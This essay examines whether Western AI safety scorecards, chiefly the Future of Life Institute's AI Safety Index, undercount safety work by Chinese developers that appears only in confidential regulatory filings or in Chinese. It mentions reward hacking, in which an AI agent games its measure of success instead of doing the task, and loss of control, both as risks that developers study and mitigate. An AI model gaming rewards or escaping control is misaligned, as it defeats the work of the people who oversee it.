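# How much safety work by Chinese AI developers goes unseen: confidential regulatory filings and Chinese-language disclosures

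## Where a Chinese developer's safety work can be recorded

Several organisations outside China compare how carefully the leading AI companies test and control their models, and Chinese companies do badly in these comparisons. One of the best known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gave no Chinese company an overall grade above D-. The graders work mainly from what companies publish. But a Chinese company may also report a safety test in a confidential submission to a regulator, or describe it only in Chinese, and outside readers may never see it. A low grade can therefore mean that a company does little, or that it does more than outsiders can see. The dispute concerns all safety practice, published or not, meaning anything a developer does to find or reduce harm from its models (testing, safeguards, internal rules, incident response).

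Chinese developers publish few safety results for specific models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine models had such results by the time of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested some of those models in private. The percentage also needs care because the count presumably includes many minor variants that nobody would expect to have a separate safety report, since nine companies would not build 857 flagship models in under six years.

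### The developers

DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou. In January 2025, its R1 model alarmed investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Z.ai, a Beijing startup formerly called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

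Moonshot AI, another startup, makes the Kimi models. Within a day of its release in July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). MiniMax is also a fast-growing startup. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, builds models in its Seed division and runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, which runs WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. SemiAnalysis also counted releases from Baidu and StepFun.

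All of these companies have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its outputs. A company that offers a model only through its own app can filter questions and answers, or cut off a user who seems to be planning harm. The company can't apply these safeguards when someone runs the model on their own computer.

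### Content safety and frontier risk

Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must submit a filing (备案) to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC decides whether to accept it. The filing includes a security assessment documenting the company's tests. The public registry of approved filings lists the names of the service and the provider but not the assessment.

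Much of what the CAC asks about is content safety, which means preventing illegal, politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise harmful outputs. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined the standard that the regulator issued in 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, some of which a Western tester would recognise, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. In a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as "undermining national unity". The researchers asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models named no programme and replied with a set text about the government's work to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups, an answer that would count as safe by the logic of the sample questions.

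Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable models, through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. One example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The vulnerabilities described in the article include some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Z.ai presented the model as a help to defenders, but acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

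A model can do well on content safety and badly on frontier risk. It might refuse every question about Taiwan and still write working attack code for anyone who asks. The methods overlap, since a team that has trained a model to refuse political questions can use the same technique for questions about pathogens. But the team would first need a set of pathogen questions, and a company that tests only for forbidden content has no reason to write one.

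The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) observe that the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to weapons or loss of control. DigiChina's *Forum* mentions that it can also mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. So when a Chinese company announces a safety team, a reader cannot tell what the team works on without seeing what it tests.

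Usage is changing quickly. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. By September, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Concordia already monitors models for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*), which is close to the list a Western evaluator would draw up.

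### One test, five possible records

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It hires virologists, who write a hundred questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, because textbooks tend to leave out this practical knowledge. Engineers prepare a version of the model that does not refuse, so that the test measures what the model can do. If the model scores as well as human experts, the company adds a filter and tests again.

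American companies run tests much like this one. The evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 includes a set of 52 laboratory protocols with three questions on each, and a comparison group of 12 people with doctorates. For the imagined Chinese test, there are five possibilities:

1. The company publishes the result in English. It might appear in a technical report, the paper in which a developer describes how it built a model and how the model performs, or in a system card, a document about the model's safety tests and safeguards. Anyone can then read the score, complain about the questions and give the company credit.

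2. The company publishes the result only in Chinese. A reader of Chinese who knows where to look will find it, and everyone else has to wait for a translator. Something similar has happened with results from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests models. It put out a Chinese-language research report on AI safety in November 2025, and readers of English got it through a translation in the newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

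3. The company gives the result only to a regulator. The virologists' findings go into an annex to the CAC filing, officials read them, and the public registry shows the name of the chatbot. Whether real filings contain anything of this kind is a separate matter. The point is only that, if one did, the public would not know.

4. The company keeps the result to itself. An internal memo records the score, the engineers add the filter, and the model really is safer for it. Outsiders may learn that a responsible team exists and nothing more. In August 2026, for example, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) relayed a Chinese press report that gave the new department's leader, its rank in the company and its origin in a data team. The listed duties run from data sourcing to quality evaluation, and nobody could infer from them whether ByteDance tests for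 biological misuse.

5. The company never runs the test. No virologist gets a call. This is a serious possibility for frontier risks in particular: Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse is comparatively thin. Several people at the conference also argued that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners.

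Suppose a researcher who reads no Chinese is filling in a table of companies' biological safety tests. If a company published its result in English, the researcher enters a score. If it published only in Chinese, told only the regulator, kept the result private or never ran the test, the researcher leaves the cell empty. From the table, the researcher can't tell a company that found and fixed a danger without reporting it in English from one that never checked.

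In the Future of Life Institute's table of evidence on biological and chemical risk, the entries for DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max are both "Not Mentioned". The institute found no details of any evaluation for Z.ai's GLM-5. The French company Mistral also has a "Not Mentioned" entry, so these entries are not unique to Chinese developers and can have explanations other than a CAC filing. The institute writes that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation".

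A company may keep the full record of a safety test internally, send a summary to the regulator and publish one line about it. It therefore makes sense to classify each piece of information, rather than the test as a whole, by the widest audience that can read it. If a company publishes a sentence stating that a biological test took place, that fact is public, but the score may still be internal.

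Information can also move from a company's internal records to its public ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek posted an internal policy on its website on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts the company's unreleased models into three risk tiers. A comparison that closed on 2 December would have missed it. The posting date does not show whether DeepSeek's staff had already followed these rules for a year or the company had written them in November. Knowing that the tiers exist also does not tell a reader how any particular model scored.

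### The undercount

The undercount is the gap between the safety practices a developer has and those a comparison credits it with. Work that a company reports only in Chinese, submits only to a regulator or keeps internal can add to this gap. A blank in the comparison does not add to it if the company never ran the test. The size of the gap also depends on the grader, who will miss less if they read Chinese or persuade the company to answer a questionnaire.

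Judging how much an undercount matters requires knowing what the missing tests cover, as well as how many there are. In a hypothetical case, a developer has carried out eight safety tests. It published two in English and one in Chinese, described four in its CAC filing, and recorded one only in an internal memo. A grader who reads only English would miss six of the eight. The four tests in the filing concern political content, the Chinese-language one concerns discrimination, and the internal one is the virologists' test. If the grader is asking about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, five of the six missing tests are irrelevant, and only the virologists' test could support a better grade.

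How much safety work goes unseen is a separate question from whether that work addresses the risks the comparisons cover. People who argue about Chinese AI safety often answer one question and treat the other as settled. A large volume of confidential testing would show that Chinese developers do more safety work than is publicly visible, but not that anyone had checked whether a model could help with pathogens. Conversely, a company might have very little unpublished work, but that work could be a careful biological evaluation. A grader who dismissed the undercount as small would then have misjudged the company on biological risk.

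China's first national standards on AI security, published in final form in 2025, covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks, AI Safety in China reported at the time. Unseen work that companies did to meet those standards is therefore probably mostly content safety. In early 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, so models tested since then may have records that cover those risks too. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, still found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed frontier risk, so a developer that ran the virologists' test by that date would have done so without a national rule requiring it.

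## How Western comparisons gather their evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the evidence it gives to the graders of its AI Safety Index, so outsiders can follow how the graders turn empty cells in a table of safety tests into a grade.

### The AI Safety Index, step by step

The July 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly from a leaderboard of model quality as of 11 April 2026, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The three Chinese companies are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have no grade.

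For each company, the staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a narrow question, such as whether the company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. Most of the evidence came from public documents available by 3 June 2026, including system cards, research papers, company policies and press reports. On 20 April the staff also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they seldom publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in the past.

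Companies can use the survey to report tests they never published. They can also confirm that they didn't do something when the public record is blank, as Z.ai did when it answered that it had commissioned no external testing before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the survey and lost marks, because answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Still, Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so answering can't have added much to its score.

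Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and chose how to weigh the indicators in each. One grader might base most of the Risk Assessment grade on the tests for dangerous capabilities, while another might treat them as one indicator out of six. The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed about a company such as DeepSeek.

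At least one grader can presumably read a Chinese safety report, since Yi Zeng works in Beijing. But the graders work from sheets that the staff have filled in, so they are unlikely to see a document the staff missed. The Future of Life Institute says it used consistent search protocols for all companies but does not mention which languages it searched in. The staff did use some Chinese material. One entry cites a finding by China's National Cyber Security Information Center that Z.ai's Qingyan app collected more information than users had authorised.

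### The scores

Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. A D- begins at 0.7 and the institute rounds down, so xAI's 0.65 is an F. The last two columns below give the grades in two of the six domains.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
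| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

Companies that publish little get poor grades wherever they are based. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than xAI, and all three Chinese companies score higher than the French company Mistral.

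The December edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Over the next seven months, Alibaba Cloud kept its grade and the grades of the other two Chinese companies fell. A grade of D begins at 1.0, so DeepSeek lost at least half a point if the institute rounded the same way in December. Some of the decline may come from changes in the method, since the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Timing may also have hurt DeepSeek, because V4, the model the graders assessed, came out after 11 April, which left the company less than eight weeks to publish anything about it before the evidence cutoff.

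The Chinese companies do worst in Risk Assessment, where the grade depends heavily on what a company has written about its own tests, and best in Current Harms, where four of the nine indicators are benchmarks run by outsiders. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that covers violence, fraud and discrimination among other risks, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max preview scored 0.98, the best of the eight models with results. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came first, with 0.94, on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 tests based on government regulations and company policies. This pattern would appear if the grades missed safety work the companies had done, but also if the companies had trained their models to refuse well and never checked whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

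Staff also have to decide what counts as a safety test. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The Future of Life Institute recorded the score but called it "not related to risk assessment", although the institute lists the same benchmark among Anthropic's cyber risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7. The distinction is defensible, because Anthropic used its result to judge how dangerous the model was, while Z.ai apparently reported a measure of skill. But both scores are evidence of how well a model can hack, and Z.ai would probably have received more credit if it had reported its score under a heading about risk. Part of the undercount may therefore consist of results that are already public and in English.

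### The allowance for Chinese rules

Poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. The Future of Life Institute also admits that it cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful, so a company that exaggerates its testing may get more credit than it deserves.

To make the comparison fairer, the institute gives its graders a summary of Chinese rules, sorted into five kinds, from binding national laws to policy guidance. Each domain's grading sheet includes the relevant rules. In the summary, the institute suggests that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because the government expects different things of them, and it lets the graders draw their own conclusions.

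A grader can learn from such a summary what a company ought to have done, but not whether the company did it or how the model performed. For watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that others can recognise it, the staff assumed compliance. They entered a "Yes" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because a 2025 national standard requires labels, and cited no check of the companies' products. The same entry mentions that the government has taken action against companies that broke the rule, so some companies evidently haven't complied. The Index may therefore overcount safety work here by crediting a Chinese developer with a practice it doesn't have.

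The Future of Life Institute says of each of the three Chinese companies that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Read literally, this means that the companies already get most of their marks because of regulation, and that making the filings public would partly confirm what the graders had assumed.

The scores limit how far that reading can go. All three companies operate under the same national rules. If the graders gave each company equal credit for those rules, that credit can't be more than 0.47, DeepSeek's entire score, so something else must account for about 0.4 points of Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores. The reviewers mention possible explanations, including both companies' dedicated safety teams and Alibaba's relatively open disclosure of its models' tendency to misbehave. The companies also received very little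 credit for the rules in Risk Assessment, where all three got an F.

The remark is probably meant mainly as criticism. Alongside it, the institute urges the companies to move beyond "passive deference to regulation" and calls leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". The graders give the Chinese companies some credit for regulation, but they also want to see work that officials did not require.

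Regulation also affects American companies' grades. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, not all of them in force when the Index appeared, require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Graders can read the documents that American companies publish to comply with these laws, but the document a Chinese company produces under the filing rules goes to the CAC. Two companies could therefore do equal amounts of work to satisfy their governments and get very different grades.

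### Which indicators a filing could satisfy

Opening the filings would be relevant to only some of the 37 indicators. The table below sorts them generously, placing an indicator in the first row if a company's confidential filing to a regulator could in principle satisfy it, whether or not real filings contain such information.

| What could satisfy the indicator | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
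| A confidential document | 13 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; methods for drawing out hidden capabilities; human uplift trials; independent review of evaluations; external testing before release; the four parts of a safety framework; response to incidents; internal monitoring of models; quality of the whistleblowing policy; reporting of incidents to governments |
| Publication or another public act | 14 | Bug bounties; existential safety strategy; published safety research; support for outside researchers; openness of the whistleblowing policy; nine of the ten Information Sharing indicators, such as disclosing system prompts and joining international commitments |
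| Direct tests of the models | 4 | HELM Safety; AIR-Bench; TrustLLM; the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks |
| Facts that outsiders can establish | 6 | Protection of safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; military use; company structure; reporting culture |

The first row is an upper limit. It includes the four indicators on safety frameworks, which belong there only if graders accept unpublished frameworks. The Future of Life Institute defines that domain as an evaluation of published frameworks, so DeepSeek's risk policy would have earned no credit before the company posted it in December 2026. A whistleblowing policy also has no obvious place in a filing about a chatbot.

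That leaves the five Risk Assessment indicators as the most important ones, and two of them do little to explain why the Chinese companies trail. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures whether people with access to a model get better at causing harm than people without it. The institute found no such trial of any of the nine companies' current flagship models, and no independent review of any company's safety evaluations. Anthropic's entry describes two uplift trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek's reads only "Not Mentioned". A Chinese company whose filing contained an uplift trial of its current flagship would be ahead of its American competitors on that indicator.

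Some graders also treat missing information more leniently than others. The Future of Life Institute reports that, on governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F, while Alibaba Cloud, which had a documented case of retaliation, received a D-.

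### How far the scores could move

Each domain makes up one-sixth of the overall score, so raising a company's Risk Assessment grade by a full point would add only 0.17 points overall. The estimates below add such gains to the published scores. They treat an F as zero, which exaggerates the gain, because an F covers any score below 0.7.

| If the filings were opened | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
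|---|---|---|---|
| Published score, for comparison | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Risk Assessment rises to D | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Risk Assessment rises to C | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks both match Anthropic's grades | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.30 |

On the institute's grading scale, a D in Risk Assessment means "fragmented assessments" with no external review. The companies might get a D if their filings held many tests of political and other harmful content and very little on weapons or hacking. A C means "partial assessments", so the filings would need real tests for at least some dangerous capabilities. The last row assumes that the filings hold both tests and internal rules as good as Anthropic's, and that the graders waive the requirement to publish a framework. In that case, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta but stay well behind Google DeepMind. A confidential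 document could also satisfy four other indicators, which might raise the scores a little more, though each shares its domain with indicators that a filing couldn't change.

The D seems the most realistic of these cases, because much of what the CAC asks about is content safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would move from D- to D, and DeepSeek would still fail. Opening a filing could also lower a grade, for example if a grader had assumed from the summary of Chinese rules that Z.ai tested thoroughly, and the filing contained little evidence of it.

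These figures apply only to the Index's way of counting, and a single careful biological test could matter far more than its effect on the score would suggest.

### The SemiAnalysis count

The Index assesses roughly one flagship model per company, while SemiAnalysis tried to count every release by nine Chinese developers since 2021. Of the 857 releases in China Economic Review's summary of this count, 813 had no safety disclosure and 31 had a matched safety result. Nine of those 31 had one by launch.

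According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the study, results could concern harmful answers, attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but they counted only if the developer had published them and they belonged to a particular version of a model. Confidential filings therefore didn't count. Entries in the CAC's public registry wouldn't have counted either, because they contain no test results.

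The figures leave 13 releases that are counted neither as having a matched result nor as disclosing nothing. Their developers most likely published something about safety that was too general to match, such as a description of testing without scores or a result for a whole family of models. Of the 31, nine had results at launch and Antipov reports that 16 got them later, which leaves six unexplained. The researchers may not have been able to date those results.

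Neither account mentions whether SemiAnalysis searched Chinese-language sources. If it searched only in English, the count is too low, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that few releases have a result. If the researchers overlooked one Chinese-language result for every result they found, the share of releases with a result would rise from 3.6% to 7.2%. For the share to reach a quarter, they would have to have overlooked about 183 results, or six for each one they found.

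The total presumably includes minor variants, which are a more serious problem for the percentage. The published figures don't separate main models from variants, but as an illustration, if each company had released three important models a year, there would have been about 154 of them. In the most favourable case, where all 31 results belong to important models, 20% would have a published result and about 6% would have had one at launch. These shares are much higher than the headline figures but still low.

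The results that do exist often arrive late. Antipov gives a median delay of 42 days, and a maximum of 349, for the 16 releases whose results came after launch. A grader who stops collecting evidence a month after a launch will miss more than half of the late results, whatever language they are in.

SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Antipov calls this the most noticeable gap. But the remaining 7% or so is nearly twice the share of all releases that had results, so developers seem to have published somewhat more about reasoning models than about the rest.

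The topics tested are more worrying than the percentages. Only four of the nine results available at launch dealt with behavioural safety, meaning how the model acts when people use it. Just three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological harm. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at hacking as its American rivals, came closest to such an evaluation.

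There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for American developers. It would probably be less flattering than people expect, because Google, OpenAI and Meta have also released families of smaller open-weight models, and the same rules would count every variant. The nearest substitute is the evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected on flagship models. All five American-owned developers in the Index had published details of how they tested their flagships for biological and chemical risks, while none of the three Chinese developers had. This comparison covers only eight models, but minor variants can't distort it.

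### Other scorecards

Several other comparisons share evidence with the Index. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It also supplied the Future of Life Institute with its indicators for that domain and the evidence behind its ratings, although the Index's own experts did the grading. The institute also used a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, and added papers from companies the list didn't cover. If SaferAI overlooked a Chinese company's framework, the Index could easily repeat the mistake, and the company would then get low grades from both because of one failed search.

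The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures how much companies, including China's DeepSeek, disclose about their models. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* cites the supplement to a paper in *Nature* and an English-language disclosure page on DeepSeek's website. The graders look closely at what such documents leave out. For example, they accept that DeepSeek has clarified how it acquired the data for its V3 model, but object that it doesn't distinguish between material it crawled from the web and existing public datasets.

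A transparency index can reasonably ignore confidential filings, since the public can't read them, but missing a document that a company has published only in Chinese would be an error.

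## Three views of what the missing disclosures mean

People who agree that Chinese companies publish little about safety disagree about why. Some think the comparisons miss a good deal of real work. Others think the low marks are about right, since a company with good results would probably have published them. A third group takes a position in between, that the unpublished work exists but mostly concerns forbidden content.

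### The case that comparisons undercount

The Future of Life Institute conceded part of this case in the summer of 2025, when it gave failing grades to Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek. It said it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so Chinese companies had less need to govern themselves, whereas the United States and Britain had no such rules for frontier models. A company that has already satisfied regulators before launch may see little reason to write a second document for the public. This argument is weaker now, because several American states have since passed their own laws.

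Chinese companies may also have less to gain from publishing. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore. Sun points out that risk reports help American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. Chinese companies avoid the subject because regulators and investors are harder to win over when a model looks risky. When an American startup warns that its model could help someone build a weapon, investors also learn that the model is powerful. If a Chinese startup published the same warning, the officials who decide on its filing would read it too.

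Chang and Hsiao also cite a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks and kept the results to itself. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek did the kind of work that the AI Safety Index lists as "Not Mentioned". Chang and Hsiao describe the risks evaluated as risks to public safety and social stability, which could include much more than weapons and loss of control. DeepSeek did not comment, and nobody outside the company knows when the evaluation took place or what it covered.

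Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, offers some support for the undercount argument. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Outsiders would not see those reports. But Zhang also says that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies may therefore have less to report, which would weaken the argument.

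Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, would be a natural advocate of the view that Western grades are too low. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, took part in a visit to OpenAI in October 2026 to brief staff on Chinese AI safety. In *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, Maxwell (2026) reports that American researchers wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Maxwell does not attribute the view about grades to Tse or Ng, so the article is not evidence that they hold it.

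In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered Moonshot's efforts to curb Kimi's hacking abilities and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. A count of published test results could easily miss both of these safety practices.

Graders can't credit some public test results to any company. In July 2025 CAICT, the state think tank, published evaluations of 15 models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu). It rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, notes that CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. If graders could match the ratings to the companies, they might well lower some marks, since only four of the 15 models were rated below medium risk.

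### The case that the low marks are about right

Chinese developers are open about some of their work. DeepSeek's technical reports explain its training methods in enough detail for competitors to borrow them, and all the leading companies have released model weights. A company that can write dozens of pages on how it trained a model could add two on how it tested for biological misuse. If it doesn't, the obvious explanations are that it chose to leave them out or had nothing to report.

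This is a good argument, but safety is not the only gap in DeepSeek's disclosures. Stanford CRFM gave the company scores of zero on disclosing its largest public sources of training data and identifying its web crawler. Details about data can invite complaints over copyright or privacy. DeepSeek seems to publish what other engineers will admire and withhold what could cause it trouble. Safety results might belong in either category.

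The graders have never claimed to observe bad practice directly in every case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) lists limited disclosure first among the causes of the gap between the leading and trailing companies, ahead of weak evidence of systematic processes and uneven use of good evaluations. Writing about governance in 2026, the institute acknowledged that it had based its assessment of the lower-ranked companies largely on an absence of evidence.

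Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that Western researchers and regulators have concentrated on American developers while giving Chinese ones "a free pass". Opening the filings would probably not satisfy Remler, who describes China's rules as an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". Remler wants governments to test what the models can do, which would make the companies' paperwork much less important.

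A further argument is that work no outsider can check deserves little credit even if it exists. An outsider who hears only that a company ran a biological test can't tell whether it used a hundred questions written by virologists or ten copied from a textbook. Other developers can't learn from the test or point out its mistakes. The company can also drop it unnoticed the next time a competitor releases a better model. The Future of Life Institute mentions calls for "external verification rather than self-attestation" for reasons like these.

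I don't think we can learn much about the size of the undercount from this argument, and it would be better to discuss the two separately. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens works just as well if nobody has read about it.

Secret safety work should count for very little in a grade that measures accountability, but for as much as the evidence supports in a grade that estimates how likely a company's models are to cause harm.

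### What the companies promised

Some Chinese companies have promised to disclose more than they have disclosed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define the risks they would not accept, to decide what they would do if a model came close to posing them, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

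*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) pointed out that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. In December, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. The institute still found no published framework from the company in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. Confidential regulation can't excuse this, because Z.ai had agreed to publish one.

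The case against the other companies is weaker. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Singer found the language close to Seoul's, with similar promises on red-teaming and transparency. But the Seoul text centres on red lines for frontier risks, while the Chinese one has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models.

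In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, published an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). A company could keep several of the framework's seven promises without publishing anything. It could appoint a head of safety, red-team every model before release, protect its data and secure its servers. But in the fifth promise, companies undertake to "proactively disclose" how they govern safety and to explain potential risks. They may explain the risks in model documentation or service agreements, so a few general warnings in the terms of use might satisfy that part of the promise.

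Elmgren and colleagues write that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader objected in a comment under their article that the new text was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the 2024 pledge, and linked to a CAICT website. If those disclosures are specific, critics have missed public evidence, though a company's description of how it kept its own promise is weaker evidence than a test result.

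American companies have broken promises too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding, in the same edition of the Index, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause development near a red line. But those companies had published the pledges in enough detail for outsiders to notice the change.

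### The case that the hidden work mostly concerns content

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, accepts that Chinese companies' "safety work is real". In SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee argues that their most pressing worry is breaking a rule, especially one about politically sensitive content, because a violation could lose them future business. Companies find it hard to prioritise a catastrophe that may happen in several years when they might lose their permission to operate this year.

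Lee finds similar priorities in the government. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. Chen began with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. China has officials and researchers who work on frontier risk, but Lee thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

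Alex Colville of the China Media Project applies the argument to the industry pledge. Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the regulator's 2025 standards, which put political security first. The standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu among its drafters. Colville infers that the companies probably meant much the same thing by "safety" in the pledge as in the standards. That doesn't quite follow, because a company has commercial reasons to help write rules it must obey, whatever else its engineers worry about. Colville also acknowledges that the companies have their own internal safety benchmarks.

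The wording of the 2025 commitments gives Colville's view some support. The promise on testing large models prioritizes their reasoning and their reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or hacking. A separate promise covers misuse in "frontier fields" but does not name the fields or require a particular test.

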